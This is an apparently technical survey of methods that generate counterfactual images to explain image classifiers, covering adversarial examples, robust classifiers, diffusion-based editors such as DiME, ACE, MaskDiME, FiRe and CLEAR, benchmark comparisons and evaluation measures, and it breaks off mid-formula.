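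Freiesleben replies by imagining a classifier that gives the right answer for every image that has one. A search could still turn a 3 into the most similar 9, so counterfactuals would exist, but there would be no adversarial examples because the classifier would never misclassify an image. On this view, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. Freiesleben adds, as a smaller difference, that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

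The thought experiment shows that the two concepts differ, but it gives little help to a search algorithm, because the objective doesn't include the human judgement that determines an altered image's correct label. Under Freiesleben's definitions, an image can be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example, and for an ordinary classifier the nearest image with a different label usually is both. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) supports the mathematical side of the comparison by identifying conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and by deriving limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

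Neither side claims that an invisible change explains much to a person. The more important question is whether it reveals something true about the classifier.

### What adversarial changes reveal about a classifier

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) distinguish robust features, which still predict the class after a small worst-case change to the image, from non-robust features, which predict the class in ordinary images but which a small change can reverse. They argue that a classifier learns both kinds because ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label.

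In one experiment, researchers altered each training image in CIFAR-10 so slightly that it looked the same, but a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen target class. They then labelled the image with that class, so an altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these apparently mislabelled images reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by chance.

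In a second, harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong target, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that help identify the target class in real photographs.

These results strengthen the earlier objection that natural-image priors can hide patterns a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on such features, explanations of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier.

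They acknowledge that their experiment does not show that every adversarial example exploits patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training four more copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting weights. A change that exploits patterns in the data should also affect the copies, while one that exploits a quirk of a single network should hardly move their outputs. They counted a change as a quirk when it moved the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes.

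| Largest change per pixel value | Successful adversarial examples that exploit a quirk |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but the trend is strong. The trend matters for counterfactuals because a search for the smallest change favours the sizes at which quirks are common. A counterfactual that depends on a quirk is still accurate, since the quirk is part of that network's decision rule. But it is weak evidence of what the network learned from its training images, and retraining the same network would probably remove the quirk.

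Crawford and colleagues also found that the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training can help to identify quirks without training more networks. When they applied these transformations to adversarial examples deliberately made not to affect the copies, about 86 per cent returned to their original label. Ordinary adversarial examples, with changes of up to 16/255, kept the target label about 95 per cent of the time.

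### Robust classifiers

A counterfactual search on a robust classifier has fewer invisible shortcuts available. To make a classifier robust, adversarial training adjusts its weights to minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ within a small budget,

where L is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's output is for the correct label y. Each training step first searches for the most damaging small change to an image, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier handles the altered image better. This penalises reliance on thousands of faint patterns, whose effects such a change can add together.

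Boreiko and colleagues ran the same search on an ordinary residual network and on robust versions of it. The ordinary network assigned high confidence to the target class without any meaningful change to the image, whereas the robust versions did so only when visible features of the target appeared.

How robust a classifier is trained to be also affects its counterfactual images. In CIFAR-10 networks, a perturbation budget of 0.1 during training was too small to produce realistic changes, budgets from 0.25 to 0.75 gave similar results, and a budget of 1 brought back more artefacts.

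The main drawback of using a robust network is that the image explains that network's predictions rather than the ordinary network's. The robust network that Boreiko and colleagues used for most of their images classified 57.5 per cent of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 76.0 per cent for the ordinary network with the same architecture. The robust network may be less accurate partly because it ignores features that the ordinary network uses.

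Counterfactual images from a robust classifier can still suggest ideas to test on the ordinary one. Boreiko and colleagues noticed text-like marks in such images for "granny smith", a type of apple, and found watermarks in 90 of the 1,300 training images for that class. When they added the most common watermark to test photographs, the share of the ordinary network's "granny smith" answers that were correct fell from 90.3 to 53.2 per cent. This test was needed to establish that the ordinary network shared the robust network's flaw.

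### Sparse changes

Even with a robust classifier, squared distance tends to change the whole image, including the background. Absolute distance has the opposite problem and often turns a few isolated pixels into extreme, unnatural colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose a compromise from the general family of distances

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

where p = 1 gives absolute distance and p = 2 gives ordinary distance. They used p = 1.5. For a linear score, the best change to each pixel is proportional to its absolute weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1), as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its range. A pixel with ten times the weight of another therefore changes ten times as much when p is 2, but 100 times as much when p is 1.5. As p approaches 1, almost the entire change falls on the pixels with the largest weights.

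The usual search takes a gradient step and then moves the image back to the nearest point within the allowed distance of the original, but no efficient method exists for that second step when p = 1.5. Boreiko and colleagues instead developed a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it treats the log-probability as linear, finds the best permitted image under that approximation and moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two permitted images is also permitted, so the search always stays within the allowed distance.

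Eighteen machine-learning researchers looked at the results for 94 images and judged which versions had each of three qualities. The table gives the percentage of positive answers.

| Quality | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 |

The compromise made changes more subtle and slightly more realistic than ordinary distance did, but not more meaningful. In most answers, people still did not rate the images as realistic. Sparse changes suit some explanations better than others, because changing a colour or shape may require altering a large area. Boreiko and colleagues recommend letting people vary the budget and watch the image change. The method still needs a robust classifier, because with an ordinary one, a sparse change to the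 image can be as meaningless as a spread-out change.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) applies sparsity to interpretable features instead of pixels, which usually requires a generative model.

### Perceptual penalties

Elliott, Law and Russell, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, keep the ordinary classifier and change the distance. A tiny change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers, until it has a large effect on the output. Their objective therefore also penalises changes to the activations inside the network:

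(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative once the prediction has changed. T is a negative target for M, and Cₗ(x) is the list of activations in layer l. The second term is a perceptual penalty, which measures how different two images are by comparing the activations they produce.

The perceptual penalty concentrates the change on objects but does not make it visible, so Elliott and colleagues measure the size of the change at each pixel, blur the result and display it as a heatmap. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region and checked whether it overlapped enough with the labelled object. The error rate was 43 per cent with the penalty and 46 per cent without it. They had chosen which layers to penalise using half of the same photographs, so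 the true advantage may be smaller.

This test also assumes that a good explanation highlights the object, which would be wrong for a classifier that relies on the background. In a more direct test, they replaced the most highlighted pixels with grey, strongest first, and measured how quickly the classifier's response fell. The average remaining response was 0.07 with the penalty and 0.10 without it (lower is better).

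The method works on the classifier in use, which is a considerable advantage over training a robust substitute. But it lacks most of what distinguishes a counterfactual from a heatmap. It shows where the image changed but not what the new content looks like, and a switch to any other class satisfies its objective.

### Swapping regions from another photograph

Restricting the search to pieces of real photographs also avoids invisible changes. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with the photograph to explain and a second photograph, the distractor, that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They look for the fewest regions of the first photograph to replace with regions of the distractor to change the prediction.

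The replacement happens inside the network, where the last convolutional layer of the bird classifier represents each photograph as a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each with 512 activations. The method tries all 2,401 (49 × 49) ways of replacing one cell in the first photograph with one from the distractor, and keeps the replacement that most increases the log-probability of the target class. It repeats this search until the prediction changes. Choosing one replacement at a time does not guarantee the fewest replacements, but testing every combination would take far too long.

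On photographs of 200 bird species, the method needed an average of 7.4 replacements to flip the prediction to a random target species and 5.3 to flip it to a similar one. The most important cell stayed the same 78 per cent of the time when only the distractor photograph changed, and 42 per cent of the time when the target species changed. The explanation therefore depends more on the target species than on the choice of distractor, as it should.

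About 97 per cent of the selected regions lay on the birds, but a region and its replacement showed the same part of the body in only 20 per cent of cases. One replacement put a bird's legs where another's head had been. *SCOUT* (2020) also reports that the method sometimes selects irrelevant background. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) allow swaps only between matching parts and use several distractor images at once. They report 27 per cent more consistent matches and a search about ten times as fast.

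Goyal and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could teach people to distinguish bird species. The 26 participants, all graduate students in machine learning, saw feedback after each mistake in training and then took a test without it. They scored 78.8 per cent when the feedback included counterfactual regions, 74.3 per cent with a heatmap and 71.1 per cent with no explanation. The counterfactual group's advantage over either of the other groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

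Region swapping explains the ordinary classifier and uses only content from real photographs, but it does not produce a true counterfactual image. It changes the classifier's answer by editing a grid of activations, and there may be no photograph that produces the edited grid. Goyal and colleagues paste the corresponding pixels together only as an illustration, so the classifier might not give the pasted image the same answer as the edited grid. The method also cannot show a change that the distractor does not contain. Showing the same bird in the same pose with a slightly longer beak, for example, requires a model that can generate that image.

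## Generating realistic counterfactual images

A generative model can make such an image, and a search over the model's inputs stays among the images it can produce. If G turns an input c into an image, the counterfactual problem becomes

minimise −log p_t(G(c)) + λ d(G(c), x)

where x is the photograph, p_t is the classifier's probability for the target class and d is a distance. The methods differ in what they change, where the classifier's gradient enters and what they have to train in advance. The generator also adds content of its own, as it does in activation maximisation, so a realistic change may include details that the classifier did not need.

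### Early methods with GANs

In 2020, Singla and colleagues introduced progressive exaggeration. They trained a generator to alter a photograph so that the classifier assigns it a chosen probability. Raising this probability in steps produces a series of images in which the relevant features gradually become stronger. The method uses the classifier's gradient only to train the generator, so after training, each new image takes a single pass through the generator.

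StylEx, which Lang and colleagues published in 2021, looks for separate attributes that move the classifier. It trains a GAN whose images depend on many "style" coordinates, along with an encoder that finds the coordinates of a given photograph. The rebuilt photograph has to receive nearly the same classifier output as the original, which discourages the generator from dropping details that the classifier uses. The search for attributes then needs only the classifier's outputs:

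1. Shift each coordinate in turn across a set of images and measure the average change in the target class's logit.
2. Keep the coordinate with the largest effect.
3. Set aside the images that this coordinate affects strongly, and repeat the search on the rest.

The result is a short list of attributes that one can display separately on any photograph. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) object that StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, so comparing several large ones takes a great deal of computation. They add that StylEx has been shown to work well for small sets of similar classes, such as bird species, but not for the hundreds of different classes in ImageNet.

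Image quality was another weakness of the early methods. Researchers often measure it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. On CelebA, a dataset of 200,000 celebrity face photographs, progressive exaggeration had an FID of 35.8 when adding or removing smiles, while DiME, the first diffusion method, had an FID of 3.17.

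### Denoising a photograph with guidance

Diffusion methods start by adding some noise to the photograph:

z_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) ε

Here ε is random noise and α_t falls as the noise level t rises. With α_t = 0.64, for example, the noisy image is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. This hides fine detail but leaves the broad layout, so the model can fill in different details as it removes the noise. More noise allows larger changes but loses more of the original.

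Each denoising step then follows the gradient of a loss that combines the classifier's error on the target class with the distance from the photograph:

z_{t−1} = μ(z_t) − Σ(z_t)∇L + fresh noise

The diffusion model supplies μ, its prediction of the slightly cleaner image, and Σ, the variance of that step. However, an ordinary classifier gives unreliable gradients on noisy images because it was trained only on clean photographs. Its gradient on z_t may point to a change in the noise that raises the score now but disappears in later steps. Training the classifier on noisy images would help, but the explanation would then describe a different classifier.

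Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) solved this with DiME, described in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. At each step, DiME runs the ordinary denoising process to the end, gives the clean image to the classifier and uses the classifier's gradient at that image to guide the step. It starts at step 60 of 200, so each image takes roughly 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, put the total at about 1,800.

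Backpropagating through all these steps would take too much memory. DiME instead solves the noising formula for the clean image and treats ε as fixed, so that

∇L at the noisy image ≈ (∇L at the clean image) / √α_t.

In the example above, this multiplies the clean gradient by 1.25. The approximation leaves out how the denoising would change with z_t. If the final image does not flip the prediction, DiME repeats the run with a larger weight on the classifier's loss, trying 8, 10 and 15 in turn.

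FastDiME (2024) replaces the inner denoising runs with a one-step estimate of the clean image,

x̂ = (z_t − √(1 − α_t) ε̂) / √α_t,

where ε̂ is the diffusion model's prediction of the noise. The cost then grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. But this estimate, like the one in EnergyDPS, is an average over many possible images, so it is often blurred. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, measured the effect of this shortcut by putting the one-step estimate into DiME. The flip rate fell from 97 to 55 per cent and the FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. The complete FastDiME does much better, with a flip rate of 99 per cent and an FID of 4.18. It also restricts edits to areas where the estimate already differs noticeably from the photograph.

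### DVCE borrows a robust classifier

DVCE, the method in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, also uses the one-step estimate. It starts halfway through a 200-step process and guides each step with

0.1 g/‖g‖ − 0.15 ∇d/‖∇d‖,

where g is the classifier's gradient and d is the absolute distance from the photograph. Dividing each gradient by its length gives the two weights a similar effect on every image, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

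When Augustin and colleagues used this method with an ordinary classifier, the photographs hardly changed. Adversarial changes made the classifier highly confident in the target class, even though it received denoised images. An ordinary classifier's gradient is therefore hard to interpret even on clean photographs, so noise is only part of the problem.

DVCE's solution is to take the gradient of a second, robust classifier and turn it towards the gradient of the classifier under study. Let v be the direction of the studied classifier's gradient. If the robust gradient lies within an angle α of v, DVCE uses it unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the direction

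u = cos α · v + sin α · w,

where w is the direction of the part of the robust gradient at right angles to v. As long as α is below 90 degrees, a small enough step along u still raises the studied classifier's probability for the target class.

This guarantee still allows most of the step to come from the robust classifier. With α = 60 degrees, u contains 0.5 of v and 0.87 of w. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients during the generation of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60 degrees in 97.73 per cent of cases. The paper concludes that one cannot attribute the resulting changes to the studied classifier alone. DVCE's images flip that classifier's prediction, but they may do so while showing features that the robust classifier relies on.

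### ACE filters an adversarial attack

ACE, from *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), searches over pixels and uses the diffusion model as a filter between the pixels and the classifier. The filter F adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and removes it again. As *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) explains, ACE runs an adversarial attack through this filter, which amounts to

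minimise L_class(F(x′)) + λ d(x′, x).

The gradient passes back through the classifier and the filter's denoising steps to the pixels. If the filter removes a faint pattern of pixel changes, that pattern cannot affect the classifier's output, so adding it does not help the search. The filter therefore makes an ordinary classifier behave more like a robust one.

In a second stage, ACE finds the areas where the result differs most from the photograph, then runs the diffusion model again to blend the changes in those areas into the original. ACE needs no second classifier, so its changes are easier to attribute than DVCE's. However, the filter also removes any faint patterns that the ordinary classifier uses.

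### Leaving the object free to change

All these methods penalise change everywhere, so a large object costs more to alter than a small one. For DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues designed a loss that penalises changes only to the background:

d = a‖(1 − S′) ⊙ (z − E(x))‖² + b‖(1 − S) ⊙ (D(z) − x)‖²

S is a mask with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, S′ is the same mask at the resolution of Stable Diffusion's compressed images, and ⊙ multiplies the values at each position. E compresses the photograph, D turns the compressed image z back into pixels, and a and b are weights. The search maximises log p_t(D(z)) − d by adjusting the starting noise and text codes, as in DiG-IN's visualisations of units. Because the object is free to change, a minivan can become a convertible with a different outline.

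To find a good starting point for the search, DiG-IN first has a vision-language model describe the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach". It then finds noise and text codes that reproduce the photograph from this description, and replaces "dog" with "cat". To preserve the layout, it reuses the original run's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image. It also uses these maps to pick points on the object, from which a segmentation model draws the mask.

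The classifier plays no part in making this starting image, which usually already shows a cat generated by Stable Diffusion. The classifier often assigns these images low confidence for the target class, and they often contain more changes than necessary, so the search then raises the confidence and restores the background. Some of the final image's realism and some of the cat's features therefore come from Stable Diffusion. In a user study, people preferred DiG-IN's images in 59.5 per cent of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1 per cent.

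The loss is also based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the object rather than the background. If a classifier recognises a crab partly from the sand, penalising background changes discourages the edit that would reveal this. For individual neurons, Augustin and colleagues reverse the mask, keeping the object fixed and letting the background change.

### Text in place of gradients

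The team that developed DiME published TiME in 2024. TiME treats the classifier as a black box, using its predictions but not its weights or gradients. It groups training images by predicted class and learns a new text embedding for each class from its group. To make a counterfactual image, it finds noise from which a text-to-image model can reproduce the original image, then generates the image again from that noise with the target class's embedding.

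The learned code describes everything the images in a group have in common, including any features the classifier does not use. If most photographs classified as "smiling" show women, the code may also make a face look more feminine. TiME is less effective when the relevant detail is small. On street scenes from BDD100K, where the classifier predicts whether a car should go forward or slow down, TiME flipped 82 per cent of predictions with an FID of 51.5, compared with 99.9 per cent and an FID of 1.02 for ACE.

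### Masks that follow the classifier

Many recent methods confine the edit to part of the image. RCSB (2025) and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) choose that region before denoising starts. MaskDiME recalculates it at every denoising step, because the parts of a face that affect the classifier can shift as the edit adds a smile.

At each step, MaskDiME measures the gradient of the classifier's loss at every pixel of the current clean estimate. The pixels with the largest gradients form one mask, M, and the strongest of those form a smaller mask, m. The method slightly widens both masks and applies them in two places:

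z_{t−1} = M ⊙ (guided denoising step) + (1 − M) ⊙ (the photograph with noise at level t − 1)

x_{t−1} = m ⊙ (one-step clean estimate) + (1 − m) ⊙ (the photograph)

A 128 by 128 CelebA image has 16,384 pixels. For smiles, M initially covers 5 per cent of them, or about 819, and m covers half of those.

The second mask is smaller because the classifier's gradient fades as the clean image comes to resemble the target class, and the penalties on change then start to outweigh it. Restoring more of the photograph keeps the classifier less certain, so its gradient stays useful for longer. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the smaller second mask made little difference to the FID or the flip rate, but masking itself greatly reduced the FID. With strong guidance, the FID was 15.94 without a mask, 4.21 with a fixed mask and 0.71 with masks that changed at each step.

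*FiRe* keeps the noise level fixed as well. It mixes 0.6 times the photograph with 0.4 times random noise, then updates this noisy image up to 15 times. A separately trained network predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier's gradient passes back through that network to the noisy image. Once an area becomes editable, it stays editable, so a half-formed smile can keep developing. A second mask with soft edges controls which changes appear in the finished image.

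The size of update k depends on how far the target probability p still is from 0.85, the value at which the search stops:

η_k = 0.02 × (k/14) × (0.85 − p)/0.85

At k = 7 with p = 0.425, both fractions are one half, so η_k is 0.005. The first update, k = 0, uses a fixed value of 0.006. Stopping early avoids the needless changes that can result from raising the classifier's confidence further. On CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of the face dataset, turning off early stopping raised the FID from 1.98 to 3.47 and the average number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 1.42.

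The fixed noise level helped less than the masks. With the same clean-image network and no masks, the FID was 31.49 when the noise level fell step by step and 19.13 when it stayed constant. Adding FiRe's masks lowered it to 3.97. Scaling the noise by only 0.2 lowered the flip rate to 87 per cent, while scaling it by 0.6 gave nearly the same flip rate as 0.4 but an FID of 8.14.

### Preserving regions in compressed images

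Working on compressed images is faster, but decompressing them slightly alters details throughout the picture. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by copying back the original pixels outside the editable region. It finds that region with Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the areas that support the target class, and keeps the largest connected part of the strongest areas. The region changes during the search and limits where the classifier can steer the compressed image.

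CLEAR uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the model predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move to become realistic. The classifier's gradient gives another direction, u, which makes the target class more likely. When u points partly against v, CLEAR splits it into a part u∥ that opposes v and a part u⊥ at right angles to it. It then weakens only the opposing part:

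û = u⊥ + (1 − β)u∥, where β = −cos(u, v)/0.5, limited to values from 0 to 1.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.7, 2.4). The length of u is 2.5, so the cosine is −0.28 and β is 0.56. The opposing component shrinks from −0.7 to about −0.31, while the 2.4 component stays the same.

Across five tasks, CLEAR kept 83 to 89 per cent of the opposing part on average. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, keeping all of it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing it reduced the flip rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent. Changing the class therefore seems to require some of the part that opposes the generator.

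Copying the original pixels guarantees that nothing changes outside the region but, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, does not show that the region is the right one. A smile classifier might use both the mouth and the eyes, but the largest connected area may contain only the mouth. FiRe's masks have the same restriction at each update. A compact edit is therefore partly a result of the method and does not prove that the classifier ignores the rest of the face.

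### Concept switches

C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, builds named concepts into the diffusion model. In the middle of its denoising network, a layer estimates the probability of attributes such as "smiling" and "young". The rest of the network uses these estimates to predict the noise. To add a smile, the user sets "smiling" to 1, and the method exaggerates the difference this makes:

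ε̂ = (1 + w)ε(with the switch) − wε(without it)

The main tests used w = 3. A mask based on a classifier's gradient limits the noise prediction to the relevant areas. Outside those areas, C-VCE uses the exact noise separating the current image from the original, so removing it leads back to the original.

The switch therefore determines what the change looks like, but only in the regions selected by the classifier's gradient. The image shows the diffusion model's concept of a smile, and one has to check afterwards whether a separate classifier's prediction changes. Training also requires images with concept labels.

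Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE only with a version of DVCE for compressed images. C-VCE flipped 97.9 per cent of predictions, while the DVCE version flipped 99.8 per cent, but C-VCE's average change per pixel was 31 per cent smaller. A face detector failed on 2.4 per cent of C-VCE's images and 3.8 per cent of the DVCE version's.

The two methods differed much more when the task was to add a beard to a woman's face, which is a rare combination in CelebA. The DVCE version flipped 75 per cent of predictions, often with visible artefacts, while C-VCE flipped only 1.3 per cent. Oueslati and colleagues present C-VCE's low rate as faithfulness to the correlations in the data. It can be a drawback for someone studying a classifier, since unusual combinations are often the best way to find out which of two correlated features the classifier uses.

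### Diffusion autoencoders

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) avoids a separate search for each image. An existing image encoder, such as CLIP's, turns the photograph into a vector z. A diffusion model trained to rebuild photographs from such vectors also keeps a noise image, which preserves details missing from z. The method divides the encoder's space into directions v₁, v₂ and so on, using labelled attributes or the main ways in which the vectors vary.

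To explain a particular classifier, the method first fits a linear score w·z that imitates its answers. It then moves z along one direction at a time until the score has the same size and the opposite sign:

z′ = z − 2(w·z)/(w·v_k) v_k

Let w = (2, 1) and z = (3, −2), which gives a score of 4. Changing only the first coordinate of z to −1 lowers the score to −4, and so does changing only the second to −10. A single photograph can therefore have several counterfactual images, each with a different change.

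The second change has to be twice as large because the score gives that coordinate half the weight. Very large moves can produce vectors that the diffusion model cannot turn into good images. The formula also goes well past the boundary, so it does not give the smallest change. Most importantly, it flips the linear imitation's prediction, and the original classifier may respond differently. But the method needs only the classifier's outputs and can produce images very quickly.

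### Results on shared benchmarks

The fairest available comparison covers adding and removing smiles on CelebA-HQ at 256 by 256 pixels, using results collected in *FiRe* and by Zeng and colleagues. Face similarity, which has a maximum of 1, compares the person before and after the edit. The split FID compares altered images with a separate half of the photographs, so a method gains less from copying pixels.

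| Method | Flip rate (%) | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| ACE (absolute distance) | 95.0 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| TiME | 97.1 | 0.79 | 2.97 | 10.98 | 23.8 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4 | 0.94 | 1.41 | 2.51 | 18.1 |
| FiRe | 99.9 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.98 | 17.9 |
| CLEAR | 99.6 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 2.18 | 17.4 |

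The newer methods keep the face closer to the original and flip slightly more predictions. The ordinary FID overstates their advantage in realism. DiME's FID is about seven times MaskDiME's, but its split FID is only about one and a half times as high. The differences among the last three methods are too small to rank them.

The methods also use different generators, and most results for older methods come from earlier papers. Guo and colleagues chose MaskDiME's guidance strength for each dataset by looking at the images. Overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark developed MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR, so a comparison by another group would be useful.

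The methods differ much more in speed. On the smaller CelebA images, FiRe took 6.37 minutes to make 1,000 counterfactual images, about a third of MaskDiME's time. MaskDiME was about 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME and more than 30 times as fast as DiME, though on a different type of GPU. On CelebA-HQ, CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. These times exclude training, which took 20.4 hours on four GPUs for FiRe's CelebA generator.

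Faces are an easy case because a smile changes a small, predictable area. Turning a sorrel (a reddish-brown horse) into a zebra, or the reverse, is harder. The next table gives results for this pair of ImageNet classes, with similarity measured by a general image encoder.

| Method | Flip rate (%) | Similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.0 | 0.19 | 222.9 |
| FastDiME | 14.0 | 0.22 | 96.5 |
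| ACE (absolute distance) | 47.0 | 0.92 | 84.5 |
| DVCE | 57.8 | 0.62 | 33.1 |
| RCSB | 94.7 | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| MaskDiME | 99.7 | 0.94 | 32.5 |
| CLEAR | 99.9 | 0.96 | 24.3 |

The figures for DiME, FastDiME and DVCE come from the RCSB paper, and better settings might improve them. Even so, a method that works on faces may not work on ImageNet. RCSB produces by far the most realistic images here, but it flips somewhat fewer predictions than MaskDiME and CLEAR.

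A high flip rate can include adversarial changes, so Bender and Morik counted a flip only if the image also changed the answer of a second network trained to imitate the classifier. They tested a hair-colour classifier whose training images almost always linked blond hair with women. By this stricter count, FastDiME succeeded on 12 per cent of images, DiME on 20 per cent, ACE on 26.5 per cent and their own autoencoder on 42 per cent. The smooth counterfactual explorer, a slower method that first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, reached 92 per cent. The autoencoder made about 12 images per second, compared with 1.25 for FastDiME and roughly 0.01 for DiME and ACE.

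### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether the classifier's gradients are available. Without them, the main options are TiME and the diffusion autoencoder, which both describe the classifier indirectly, through learned text codes or a linear model that imitates it. With gradients, ACE, MaskDiME, FiRe, CLEAR and DiG-IN can all work on an ordinary classifier without needing a robust one. DVCE is harder to justify for an ordinary classifier because so much of its guidance comes from sources other than that classifier.

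The choice of method also depends on which generator is available. DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, which already covers many kinds of object, so it suits everyday photographs for which no specialised model exists. ACE and MaskDiME need a diffusion model trained on similar images, and CLEAR needs a flow-matching model. FiRe usually requires training a new generator, which is worthwhile only for a large number of images. C-VCE suits questions about concepts for which labels are available.

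For a small change in a known place, such as a smile, a tight mask keeps the rest of the photograph intact. CLEAR's region covers 5 per cent of the image for smiles but 30 per cent for ImageNet classes. DiG-IN is better suited to changes in an object's whole shape. If the background might affect the classifier's output, it is safer to start with a method that can edit the whole image, such as ACE, and add a mask only after seeing where the changes occur.

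MaskDiME is a sensible starting point when computing resources are limited and a suitable diffusion model exists. It needs no extra training and uses about a tenth of the GPU memory that ACE and RCSB require. A second method with a different generator is worth running for a few important images. A feature that appears in both sets of images is less likely to be an artefact of one generator, although both generators may have learned the same correlations from their training photographs.

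## Judging a counterfactual image

An adversarial example flips the prediction, stays close to the original and looks like a photograph, so it can score well on most measures researchers use to compare counterfactual methods. Researchers therefore also need to test a method on cases where they already know the right answer, such as a classifier in which they have planted a spurious feature.

### What the usual measures miss

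The flip rate is N_flipped / N_total, where N_total counts every attempt. It shows whether a method works at all, but it no longer distinguishes well between recent methods. In a test in *FiRe* on removing signs of a pacemaker from chest X-rays, all six methods and variants flipped between 97.7 and 100 per cent of predictions.

A smaller distance between the original and counterfactual images means that less has changed, but the explanation can be worse. If a classifier is almost undecided between "smiling" and "serious", people learn more from a clear change to the mouth than from faint changes to unrelated pixels, even though the clear change produces a larger distance.

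The FID, the usual measure of realism, compares the features that a separate image network computes from real and altered images:

FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^(1/2))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features of the real images, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the altered images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula does not include the classifier. If a method returned every photograph unchanged, its FID against those same photographs would be zero, the best possible score.

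Researchers count the attributes that change by running a network that recognises features such as make-up and glasses on the image before and after the edit. A low count suggests a focused edit, but the count misses any attribute the network doesn't recognise. A faithful counterfactual image can also have a higher count, because if a hair-colour classifier relies on make-up, the image may have to change the make-up.

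Diversity measures how much several counterfactual images of the same photograph differ. The DiME paper used a perceptual distance for this, so two images that both add a smile but have different backgrounds could count as diverse, although they give the same reason for the prediction.

### Realism and small changes do not ensure fidelity

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) introduced a new set of measures and a new method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). The paper starts from the idea that explaining a classifier differs from editing a photograph, because showing the right feature matters more than how good the image looks.

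A generative model does not solve the problem, because a classifier's score can also vary erratically among realistic images. Suppose s measures how far a serious face has moved towards a smile, and the classifier predicts "serious" while its score is above zero. The score is 2 − s, except for a narrow dip to −0.1 at s = 0.3. The smallest realistic change that flips the prediction is then about 0.3, where the face has hardly changed. Another classifier with the same trend but no dip would give that face a score of 1.7 and still classify it as serious, and its prediction would not flip until s = 2.

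Like the quirks that Crawford and colleagues measured, the dip is part of the first classifier's decision rule but is a poor guide to how that classifier classifies other faces. SCE's developers use "fidelity" to mean following the classifier's main trends, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of being true to it.

### Measures of fidelity, sparsity and diversity

SCE's developers took three requirements from Swartout and Moore's 1993 work on expert systems. An explanation should be faithful to the system, understandable to people, and informative enough to act on.

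Their first measure of fidelity is the non-adversarial rate. Like Bender and Morik's stricter count of flips, it uses a distilled copy, a second network trained to imitate the classifier, here from different random starting weights. The rate is the share of successful counterfactual images that also flip the copy's prediction:

NA = N_flipped both / N_flipped

The second measure, the dominant rate, applies when two features compete and researchers know which one usually has more influence:

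DR = R_actual / R_true

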